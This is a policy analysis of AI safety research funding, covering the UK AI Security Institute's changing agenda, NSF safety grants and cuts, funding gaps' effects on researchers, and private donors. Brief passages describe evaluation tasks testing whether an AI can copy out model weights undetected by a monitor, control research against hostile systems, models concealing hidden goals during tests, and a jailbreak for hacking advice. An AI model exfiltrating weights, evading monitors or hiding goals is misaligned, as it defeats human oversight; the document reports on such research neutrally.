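| Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | "Dual-use capabilities" | "Cyber misuse" and "dual-use science" | Kept |
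| Safeguards against misuse | Testing their limits | Testing and improving them | Kept |
| Loss of control | Deception, self-replication, resisting intervention | "Autonomous systems", plus research on control | Expanded |
| Alignment | General research on safer AI systems | A priority with its own team | Expanded |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | "Human influence" | Kept under a new heading |
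| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Excluded by the minister | Dropped |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime | Cybercrime only | "Criminal misuse", with the Home Office | Added |
| Security partners | Advice from defense and security experts | Named partnerships with security agencies and the defense laboratory | Strengthened |

The institute kept methods as well as questions after it was renamed. As the AI Safety Institute, it planned "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with an AI model's help and what they can do with existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* proposed the same comparison for unskilled hackers and for people seeking help with other crimes. By then, the institute's researchers had also turned the earlier concern about self-replication into 50 test tasks. One task checks whether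 an AI system doing a legitimate job can also copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a second model detecting it.

Criminal misuse was a new subject, but the researchers could study it with familiar techniques. They wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to produce a large set, gave them to various models and had another model grade each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. This measures how readily a model complies, not how much it would help a criminal. The researchers acknowledged this limit and noted that they had tested only single requests in text.

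Research on loss of control gained ground under the new name. The AI Security Institute listed work on "control", meaning safety measures designed to work even if an AI system tries to defeat them. In this research, one group plays the part of the hostile system and another tries to contain it. The institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published the day after the main agenda, states that no known technical method would reliably prevent harm from loss of control over AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks). The government let staff set that problem, so it probably wanted more than research on terrorists and hackers.

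This is relabeling, in which researchers continue similar work under a name or purpose that suits the current funder. It saved most of the agenda, but the institute's remit became narrower. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a fact-checking organization, objected to the change. The 2025 agenda's definitions of its six risk areas do not mention privacy or democracy, both of which appeared in the 2023 plans, although work on human influence may partly cover democracy.

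The institute has also become more secretive. In 2023 DSIT promised to make the institute's work available to the world. The 2025 agenda omits details of its research on dangerous science, and staff said the work was too sensitive for them to publish all their methods and aims. Some secrecy is unavoidable in research on biological weapons, and the founding paper allowed for it. But closer ties with security agencies make it harder for outside scientists to check the results.

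The new priorities also affected outside researchers. Less than three weeks after the renaming, the UK government opened a £5 million fund for work on threats such as AI misuse and failures in critical systems. A university group studying discrimination would have had little reason to apply.

### Money, staff and a new department

| Year | Government funding announced | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Initial £100 million for the taskforce | First research team assembled |
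| 2024 | 2024–25 budget to continue each year to 2030 | 23 technical researchers in February; target of 50 to 60 by December |
| 2025 | £240 million in the June Spending Review | About 75 in September |
| 2026 | Additional £120 million in October | About 100 in May |

The institute clearly grew, but not necessarily fourfold, because the staff figures are not strictly comparable. The 2024 figure covers technical researchers, the 2025 figure is an outsider's estimate, and the 2026 figure covers all employees.

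The institute's funding is harder to compare from year to year. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the figure of £240 million for the institute. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that this came from £2 billion for the government's AI plan, and WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) reports that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same period, it averages £60 million a year.

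The size of this increase depends on what the Conservatives had promised. Araujo and colleagues put the earlier funding at £100 million until 2030, which would mean that Labour more than doubled it. But the founding paper promised a yearly amount without naming a figure, so the true increase may have been smaller. The 2026 addition is easier to interpret because it is half the size of the 2025 settlement. In May 2026, before that addition, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried in The Indian Express, put the government's backing at £360 million, which probably includes money from before the 2025 settlement.

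The institute was only one beneficiary of the renewed attention in 2026. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts more than £415 million for AI security in the October budget, including £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in computer networks. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The government chose to create this unit rather than give the job to UK AISI, whose staff already study such agents.

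The money came after a difficult summer. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and dissolved DSIT on his first day. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that most of the department's work went to the business and culture ministries, while UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings.

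In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them without good reason. The article also cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that a new department costs at least £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers soon pressed the new government to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science.

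The institute's move to the Cabinet Office resembled the plan to bring the US center's leaders into the White House. But the UK move was formal, covered the whole institute and came with a minister in cabinet. New money followed within about three months.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 UK AISI opened a fund for alignment research outside government. The fund started at £15 million, and its partners included Anthropic, Amazon and the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Greenberg, *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*). The UK government offered grants of up to £1 million. Successful applicants could also get computing power and regular advice from the institute's scientists.

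By February 2026 the fund had passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI had contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the increase. The 14 named backers included four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business), the Australian government's AI safety institute, a Canadian research organization, two British public research funders, and several foundations and investment funds. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. They would average £450,000 if they used the entire £27 million, but the government planned a second round in summer 2026 and may have held some money back.

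A pooled fund protects researchers against the loss of any one backer. If OpenAI withdrew, the next round would be smaller, but the other 13 could still pay for one. The researchers also work outside the British civil service, so a reorganization in London does not directly affect them. The fund's weak point is the institute, which runs it and supplies the scientific advice. If the institute closed, the remaining backers would have to find someone else to choose and supervise projects.

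The alignment team also chose its research questions in a way that could help them last. It proposed to sketch "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, and look for gaps in them. It expected to turn many of these gaps into well-defined problems in established fields such as theoretical computer science. Professors can then work on alignment without leaving permanent posts or changing disciplines. But they can also return to other problems when their grants end, so this approach may be better at preserving the questions than at keeping people working on them.

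The government presented the project as a way to increase public trust in AI and speed up its adoption. That justification suits ministers who want economic growth, and it survived the change of name because it doesn't depend on the word "safety" or "security".

### Four summits

At Bletchley in November 2023, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI. They named deliberate misuse and loss of control as risks, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to the UK Parliament, participants also discussed disinformation and inequality, but their views on these varied.

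The summit agenda soon expanded beyond safety. In Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI and agreed to link their new testing bodies in a network. Leading developers also made voluntary safety commitments. Britain announced research grants at the summit, and the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* later named 20 projects that would each receive up to £200,000 to study how hospitals, banks and other essential systems could cope with AI failures.

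France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but it still called for AI to be safe. Britain and the United States refused to sign, citing concerns about national security and global governance, according to Startups Magazine. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest in AI risks, though Kyle renamed the institute within days.

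India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. That week, DSIT described Britain's aims for the summit as growth, jobs and better public services. But British ministers also used the summit to announce the first 60 alignment grants, committing more to research than the £5 million fund they had opened soon after the Paris summit.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that these events and the renaming of the British and American institutes show governments moving away from checking for catastrophic risks before release, although each change had its own cause. Each host chose the title of its own summit, and as early as October 2024 Araujo and colleagues noted that France wanted more emphasis on innovation and that the debate in India was chiefly about health, education and farming. The titles are a good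 guide to what host governments wanted to talk about, but not to what researchers in Britain were working on.

### The report and the network that came out of the summits

At the Bletchley summit, governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a review of the evidence on advanced AI. His group was to summarize existing research without making policy recommendations, and a panel of national representatives would advise it. UK AISI provided the secretariat.

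Kyle sent the first full edition to Parliament's science committee on January 29, 2025, about two weeks before he renamed the institute. The warning about AI models that he quoted in his letter to Onwurah came from this report. A second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. The report's title also went against the trend of dropping the word "safety". The government called the project the "State of the Science" report in 2023, and by 2025 it had become the International AI Safety Report.

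The report probably lasted because it requires little of governments. They can accept a summary of research without agreeing on what to do about it, and a summit host that would rather discuss growth can still receive it. Its chair is an independent academic with a reputation to protect, so no single government can easily rewrite it. However, the report relies on the UK's AISI, which describes itself as the report's coordinator.

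The network of national institutes relied more on its members. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when Britain and the United States were testing models together. Rost (2026) writes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the United States later withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role has become "increasingly nominal". In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from its name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

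Cooperation continued in smaller groups. The Australian institute and the Canadian organization joined the Alignment Project, and the British agenda of May 2025 still listed the network among the institute's partners. Joint testing requires governments to share access to models and sensitive methods, and a new administration can stop that sharing immediately. Contributing to a research fund is simpler, and the money is hard to take back once researchers have received it.

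### Does the institute need a law?

Rost considers UK AISI fragile because no legislation created it, politicians rather than scientists changed its scope, and nothing would replace it if it lost political support. Rost scored six AI governance systems without a second rater, so the scores deserve little weight, but these facts about the institute are correct. Kyle could drop bias as a research topic at the institute with an announcement, and Burnham could change its supervisors by reorganizing departments.

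The institute's funding is the best evidence against this view. A Conservative government founded the institute, and Labour gave it more money in 2025 and again in 2026, after changing prime ministers, so its survival is not in obvious danger. But bias research disappeared from the agenda while the institute was growing, so a rising budget does not guarantee that research on a particular question will continue.

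A statute might have helped a little. If an act had listed discrimination among the institute's subjects, Kyle would have needed Parliament's approval to remove it. The government had a large majority, so he would probably have got that approval, but only after a public debate.

The institute's staff released Inspect, their software for testing AI models, for anyone to use and modify. Rost counts this as a partial safeguard for the institute's methods, since other researchers could continue using the software if the institute closed. They would still lack the institute's access to unreleased models and classified information.

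### Company money and company permission

Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that critics were already worried about the first institutes' closeness to industry. UK AISI describes one of its roles as "independent technical partner to labs", but it is difficult to be both independent and a partner if the institute's findings might delay a product.

Company funding is a modest problem so far. The companies' contributions to the Alignment Project support outside researchers, not the teams that test those companies' models. The contributions could still influence which kinds of alignment research get support, since companies have less reason to fund research that might imply they should slow down. A Google DeepMind scientist sits on the project's advisory board, alongside academics and the head of a nonprofit laboratory, and an OpenAI vice president described the fund as complementing the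 company's own work.

The biosecurity initiative announced in October 2026 will depend on companies much more. techUK, which represents technology companies, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access, more than the government's £165 million. The companies set the prices of their own models, so the credits may cost them far less than that. But a laboratory that builds its tools around two companies' models would find it hard to replace those models. techUK also asked the government to give UK AISI more money, and the government did. Industry support makes the institute's budget safer, but it is also likely to raise questions about how strictly the institute examines companies.

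On the public evidence, the UK AI Security Institute has been fairly strict with AI companies, and cooperating with them has evidently not stopped it from publishing results they might dislike. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its staff needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

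Access has also improved since the complaints of 2024. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain could examine almost every advanced model from the major Western developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But companies can withdraw this access at any time, and Rost points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received major American models before release. The phrase may mean that access had been interrupted, but outsiders have no reliable way to check.

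Voluntary access also limits which questions the institute can answer. Seth and Sankarapu argue that testing a model's behavior can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that the model has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals its goal during a test gives the same answers as one that has none. Examining the model's internal activity can help. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers applied to this activity caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside testers do not routinely get the access these checks require. Researchers whose agenda relies on companies' goodwill will therefore tend to favor questions they can answer from a model's outputs.

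Ministers have been reluctant to change this arrangement. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (*AI Security Institute*). After the incidents of 2026, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to give the institute statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

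In November 2026 a Commons committee asked for a full AI Safety and Security Bill. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary from the Society for Computers & Law, explains that developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A new regulator could stop dangerous training or block a release, while UK AISI would continue to supply technical evidence. Keeping the two bodies separate would let the institute's researchers keep working closely with companies without also having to punish them.

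## University grants and what happens to researchers when they stop

The American and British testing institutes pay their own staff, but university researchers mostly have to win grants. These last a few years and cover the wages of the students and junior scientists who do much of the work. The main source of grants in American computing is the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. Its computing directorate provides nearly 80% of federal funding for basic computing research at universities, according to the Computing Research Association's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*.

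### A safety program with an end date

In February 2023, eight months before Biden's order on AI, NSF invited proposals on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", meaning any system with a machine-learning component. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two fiscal years, enough for about nine awards a year. Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and large ones, which had to include experiments on a real system, up to $1.5 million over four. The foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total.

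Applicants had to define precisely what would make their system safe and show how they would prove or measure that safety. NSF wanted research on systems that competently pursue the wrong objective and on ways to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic. Both are central to AI safety research. NSF turned away projects that would only make a system more accurate, as well as research on defending systems against attackers.

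NSF announced the first awards in the autumn of 2023, giving 11 projects a total of $10.9 million. Most were closer to control engineering than to research on the feared risks of highly capable AI. A University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic traffic situations. Princeton researchers proposed a supervisor that would monitor a robot's actions and step in when necessary, and a group at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems. Only two projects dealt mainly with generative AI, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois.

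The program was also small by NSF's standards. The agency spent more than $800 million on AI in fiscal 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*, so the safety awards made up little more than 1% of the total.

NSF took a second round of proposals in January 2024 but does not seem to have published a total for that round. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who study computer-controlled machines, lists a Purdue award next to projects from the program. The award runs from October 2024 to September 2027, which fits the timing of a second round. Another project supported by NSF and Open Philanthropy, on scale-model self-driving cars, continues until July 2027, according to a copy of an award record on GrantEngine.

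NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program has not had a third round. Its web page is now marked "Archived" and lists no further deadline. The original call covered only 2023 and 2024, and the last deadline passed a year before Trump took office, so NSF would have had to plan a renewal under Biden. The three-year awards from the first round run out around the end of 2026 and the four-year awards a year later. These long grants kept researchers funded through the political change of 2025, but many of them must look for new money when NSF is making fewer grants than at any time since the early 1980s.

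### The cuts of 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF announced new priorities and began canceling grants that did not fit them. Within days it had canceled about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* reported that NSF's own list had 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion by May 21. Science education lost the most grants, 839.

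Computing was less affected. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, from a group that tracks canceled research grants, lists roughly 1,040 terminations, including 85 computing grants (about 8%) worth $44.6 million. That tally predates the end of May, so the final number was probably higher.

The AI projects that reporters identified on these lists mostly concerned AI's effects on society. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions research on reducing bias in medical information and on helping people recognize deepfakes. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado lost a grant on AI literacy that she had thought was "totally safe". She told Zimmer and Miller (2025) she suspected it was cut because its abstract contained the word "misinformation". Records in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* make her guess look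 plausible. In May 2025 Zachary Terrell, who worked for the administration's cost-cutting team, wrote that the White House had just sent a list of misinformation grants to terminate. The US center and UK AISI dropped much the same subjects that year.

Nobody has published a count of the AI safety grants that NSF canceled. The agency does not classify grants that way, and outside trackers sort them by directorate. A title search would easily give a minimum figure, because NSF required every proposal in the 2023 program to begin its title with "SLES". NSF terminated or suspended grants at some of the winning universities. Harvard had one of the 11 first-round awards, and AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that NSF terminated nearly 200 Harvard grants. Berkeley had a share in two of the awards. Grant Witness (2026) reports that in April 2026 NSF suspended 18 Berkeley grants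 over alleged failures to disclose foreign funding, which the researchers said they had never received. It is unclear whether any safety award was among these.

### A protected subject with fewer grants

The White House proposed a severe cut to NSF's budget for fiscal 2026 but promised to keep AI research at its current level (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). Congress rejected the cut. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) argues that NSF had lost its standing with the White House by then, while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it".

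NSF made about 11,380 new awards a year from 2021 to 2024 and about 8,650 in 2025, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*, puts the expected total for 2026 at about 6,100, which is 46% below the 2021–2024 average. The main reason was that $1 billion of NSF's $8.8 billion budget sat in a central account, most of it for a new program called Grand Research Challenges. NSF had also begun paying for grants in full at the start instead of year by year, which makes each grant safer from later budget cuts but means NSF can start fewer projects with the same money.

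Computing grants fell about as steeply as the rest. *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), by Granted, a company that sells help with grant applications, counts 474 new grants by August 19 from the computing directorate, which funds most academic AI research. That is 43% below the average of 838 by that date in earlier years. NSF's *Super Intelligence* still puts the agency's AI spending at more than $700 million a year, and some of the Grand Research Challenges money is for AI, so total AI spending may have changed much less than the number of professors who receive any.

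Other new federal money went to using AI rather than making it safe. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced 278 awards for applying AI to science and engineering, 168 of them to universities. UW–Madison won five, each worth $500,000 to $750,000 and lasting nine months.

### AI Forge

NSF returned to AI safety in June 2026, but framed the work as national security. It announced a program called AI Forge with the US center and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program covers interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and the White House had proposed it in its 2025 AI Action Plan. According to NSF, government officials and AI companies had agreed on 15 research problems for it.

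| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, 2023 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of an award | Up to 3 or 4 years | 12 months |
| Largest award | $1.5 million | $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Defense against attackers | Excluded | One of three main subjects |
| Applications per university | No limit | One per cycle |
| Who may lead a project | No citizenship rule in the call | US citizens and permanent residents |
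| Results | Ordinary academic publication | Open-source license expected |

The questions about a model's internal logic and reliable control survived the change of label, but the conditions for working on them became less suitable for a university. A professor needs several years of money to take on a doctoral student, and a 12-month award cannot provide it, even if the team can apply again six months later. Marge (2026), in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, had mentioned projects worth up to $3 million or more, twice the limit in the first cycle.

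Universities were still eager to take part. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its request for information. In August 2026, more than two and a half years after the last deadline of the 2023 program, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

### A month without money

The best evidence on how a funding gap like this affects the people in a lab comes from biomedicine, where economists can follow individual workers through tax records.

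Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied the R01, the standard research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An R01 lasts four or five years. The lab then has to apply for renewal, and even if it succeeds, the new money can arrive late. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of renewed grants had a funding gap of over 30 days. The economists compared people in labs with these gaps to people in labs whose renewals arrived on time, and measured how the difference between them changed after the old grants expired. All the labs won their renewals, so the comparison is not simply between weak labs and strong ones.

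In labs with a single R01, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), while professors showed no effect. About half of the people pushed out of US jobs by the gaps had left the country, and most published less afterwards. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than those in labs without a gap.

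Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than gaps of one to three months. Junior staff apparently begin to leave as soon as they cannot count on their next salary. One lab head told the economists about a technician who had already taken another job when the renewal came through. A university or foundation that wants to keep a team together therefore has to offer money within weeks, and an emergency fund that makes awards twice a year would act too late to prevent most of the losses.

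Tham and colleagues found no effect of late renewals on employment or earnings in labs with several R01s, presumably because those labs could pay people from another grant for a while. But in the period they studied, a late renewal usually affected only one grant. A second grant from the same source may not help when the government cancels a university's grants in bulk or an agency cuts its new awards by almost half. The same problem limits the value of joint funding. Open Philanthropy's $5 million made the 2023 safety program larger, but NSF distributed the money, so researchers could not draw on it separately if NSF stopped paying.

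Professors can also lose more than these averages imply, because employment data would count someone who kept a post but lost a working lab as unaffected. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, said the loss of funding had set his lab back a decade. Eddy was 60 and still had a post, but his lab was empty, and a hiring freeze made it unlikely that a younger scientist would soon take it over.

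Tham and colleagues' estimates probably understate the effects of a cancelled grant, since every lab in their sample eventually got its money. Late payment has also become more common. NIH spent its whole research budget in both 2025 and 2026 but made fewer awards and made them later in the year, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

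### When companies replace the government

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied what happens to research when federal funding falls, using records of every grant and every person paid from one at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They identified narrow fields in which federal funding suddenly and temporarily fell by at least 40%, and compared researchers already working in them with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The cuts came from budget decisions about whole programs, so an individual researcher's performance is unlikely to have caused them.

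Publications fell by about 15%, with the greatest losses among basic and highly cited work. The chance that a researcher would found a high-tech company, which is normally low, fell by about 80%. The chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, but the additional patents were less general and attracted fewer citations.

Private money explains much of this pattern. In fields that received private funding, that funding rose by 29%, and researchers' total funding fell by only 14%. But companies usually want rights over what they pay for. In more than 40% of cases where a private firm owned a patent from this research, that firm had funded the work. A substitute funder can therefore keep a lab open but change what it produces and who may use the results. All of these effects came from researchers without a recent award, which is another reason to expect trouble when the 2023 safety grants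 expire.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied NIH calls for proposals that set aside money for particular topics. He found that scientists needed a substantial increase in expected funding to move even a short distance from their existing work. This inertia helps a research agenda when its funding falls, since people do not immediately drop questions they have spent years learning to answer. It also makes a new agenda expensive to start. Consistent with this, the 2023 safety program attracted many specialists in robotics and control who could fit their existing methods to the call.

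Researchers can easily change the words they use. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined how economists' working papers changed after it became known that the government was screening grants for certain words. Economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money reduced their use of those words in sensitive contexts, compared with economists at less dependent universities. They did so even in papers with no federal funding, and their output did not fall. About half of the decline within the United States came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, so some economists may have changed their questions as well as their vocabulary. The study covers a short period. Economists also need little equipment and few paid assistants, so they can keep up their output more easily than an experimental lab could.

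An early study of the 2025 cuts, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2,291 canceled NIH grants worth $2.45 billion and found that the cancellations disproportionately affected early-career researchers. These researchers often depend on one grant, the situation in which Tham and colleagues found harm. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026) found that 89% of survey respondents thought funding delays had affected their future careers, but only a minority said that the delay of NASA's main grant call had affected their current careers. Respondents may be more worried than people who didn't answer the survey. It will take several years of employment records to establish how many people left research.

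### Why two bad years can last for twenty

A simple model shows why losses of junior people matter for so long. Take a field of 100 researchers that loses 10% of its members each year and recruits 10 new ones. Its size stays the same. In general:

next year's size = this year's size × (1 − loss rate) + recruits

Now suppose that recruitment stops for two years and the loss rate rises by two-fifths, to 14%. The size of that increase is based on Tham and colleagues' result, though they measured something narrower. After one year the field has 100 × 0.86 = 86 people, and after two years 86 × 0.86 ≈ 74.

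Then funding returns, along with the old rates of loss and recruitment. The field grows from 74 people to about 77 in the first year (74 × 0.9 + 10). The initial shortfall of 26 people shrinks by only a tenth each year, so after *t* years it is 26 × 0.9^*t*. The field has about 85 people after five years and 91 after ten, and it takes 16 years to get back to 95.

| What happens | Size after two years | Further years to reach 95 |
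|---|---|---|
| Recruitment stops and losses rise to 14% | 74 | 16 |
| Recruitment stops, losses stay at 10% | 81 | 13 |
| Losses rise to 14%, recruitment continues | 93 | 4 |
| Both go wrong, then 5 former members return in each of the next two years | 74 | 10 |
| Both go wrong, then recruitment doubles for two years | 74 | 2 |

Most of the damage comes from the missing recruits, who get less notice than researchers who resign. The last row also suggests that a funder could restore the number of researchers quickly by paying for twice the usual number of newcomers. This would not restore the lost experience, and the field would have more beginners and fewer people to supervise them. The model does not account for this because it treats all researchers as equal.

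The assumption of constant size is wrong for AI safety, where the headcount described earlier implied growth of about 21% a year. If a field loses 10% and recruits 31% of its size each year, the same two-year shock still leaves 74 people, but the field passes 100 again within two years of recovery. Without the shock, it would have had 146 people at the end of the second year, almost twice as many, and it stays about three and a half years behind its old path for as long as growth continues at the same rate. Someone who saw only the rising headcount might conclude that the interruption had done no harm.

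American AI research has also continued to recruit students. In 2025 NSF first halved its roughly 2,000 annual fellowships for doctoral students, then added 500, mostly in favored subjects such as AI and quantum science. Scientific American reports a record number of fellowships for 2026. For 2027 NSF estimates only 1,500, in line with the president's budget request, though the final number depends on Congress, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Undergraduates had fewer opportunities. Researchers counted 52 new NSF grants for summer research programs in 2025, compared with around 200 in a normal year, according to AIP. Fellowships in AI can go to students with no interest in safety, so these figures are weak evidence about recruitment into AI safety.

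### How far biomedicine resembles AI

A biologist who loses a post has fewer job options than an AI researcher. Tham and colleagues found that a funding gap made people less likely to work in American companies, government or nonprofits, so those who left were not simply moving to better-paid jobs in industry. An AI researcher with the right skills could probably find a company job quickly, at several times a postdoc's salary. The rise in unemployment and the 20% loss of earnings are therefore the parts of the biomedical evidence least likely to apply to AI researchers.

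However, researchers who find well-paid jobs do not necessarily continue their research. Someone who leaves a university project on interpretability might join a company's safety team, or might help make the company's next model more capable. Tax records would show a well-paid job in both cases, but in the second the field has lost a researcher. Employment data could therefore understate the damage to AI safety.

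Babina and colleagues' findings probably apply better to AI. Their sample covered many disciplines, and the incentives they describe are at least as strong in AI, where companies have more money than universities and guard their unreleased models closely. An AI company may have little use for a patent on a safety method and can keep the result internal instead. Outside researchers then learn nothing from it, whereas a patent would have to describe the invention.

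Companies will also continue some university agendas more readily than others. A method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests has an obvious buyer. It is harder to see who would hire a theorist to prove general limits on what any safety test can show, or a team to study rare failures in an electricity grid. Such projects depend most on public grants, or on foundations willing to act like public funders.

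Plentiful company jobs do not solve the training problem either. Companies mostly hire people universities have already trained, and they also try to recruit the professors who could train more. A doctoral student whom a professor could not fund in 2025 would have graduated around 2030 or 2031, so companies with plenty of applicants in 2026 would not yet have noticed the gap.

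## Private funding before and after the collapse of FTX

Private donors paid for so much of AI safety research that most of the field had little public money to lose when American policy changed in 2025. Its worst funding shock had come in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and the charitable fund attached to it, one of the field's donors, immediately stopped making grants.

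### The first donors

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited proposals and that summer awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, many of them at universities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, helped fund those awards and then built its own program.

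Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, recalls in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that few philanthropists took the risks seriously at the time, and that the field lacked both people and a clear strategy. So the foundation paid mainly for training programs and new research centers, and let them try different approaches. It also made some long grants, including one in 2021 that gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million over five years, a longer commitment than NSF offered in its 2023 safety program.

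Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune with Skype, has given mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. Part-time advisers recommend the fund's grants at its request. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, paid for doctoral fellowships at the Future of Life Institute. The first eight students would get five years of support, according to the *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022).

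Government grants were a small fraction of private funding. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* includes a rough table for 2024 in which NSF provides $5 million of the $189 million total, less than 3%. The table treats academia separately and does not account for uncertainty, but NSF would still be a minor funder even if the figures had large errors.

Foundations could also fund people a public agency would probably have rejected. Agencies usually have proposals reviewed by specialists in an established discipline, and few specialists worked on the behavior of AI systems that did not yet exist. An applicant to a foundation had to persuade only a donor or a small staff.

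### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. The idea came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to spend $100 million to $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). Of these, 76 were for AI, but they received only about $20 million. More went to the effective altruism movement itself and to protection against pandemics.

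The fund approved grants unusually quickly. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" personal budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and typically approved the grants they proposed within 72 hours, so a newcomer who knew a regrantor could have a grant approved within days. Regrantors chose 60 of the 76 AI grants, which averaged about $180,000. Another 15 came from a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications.

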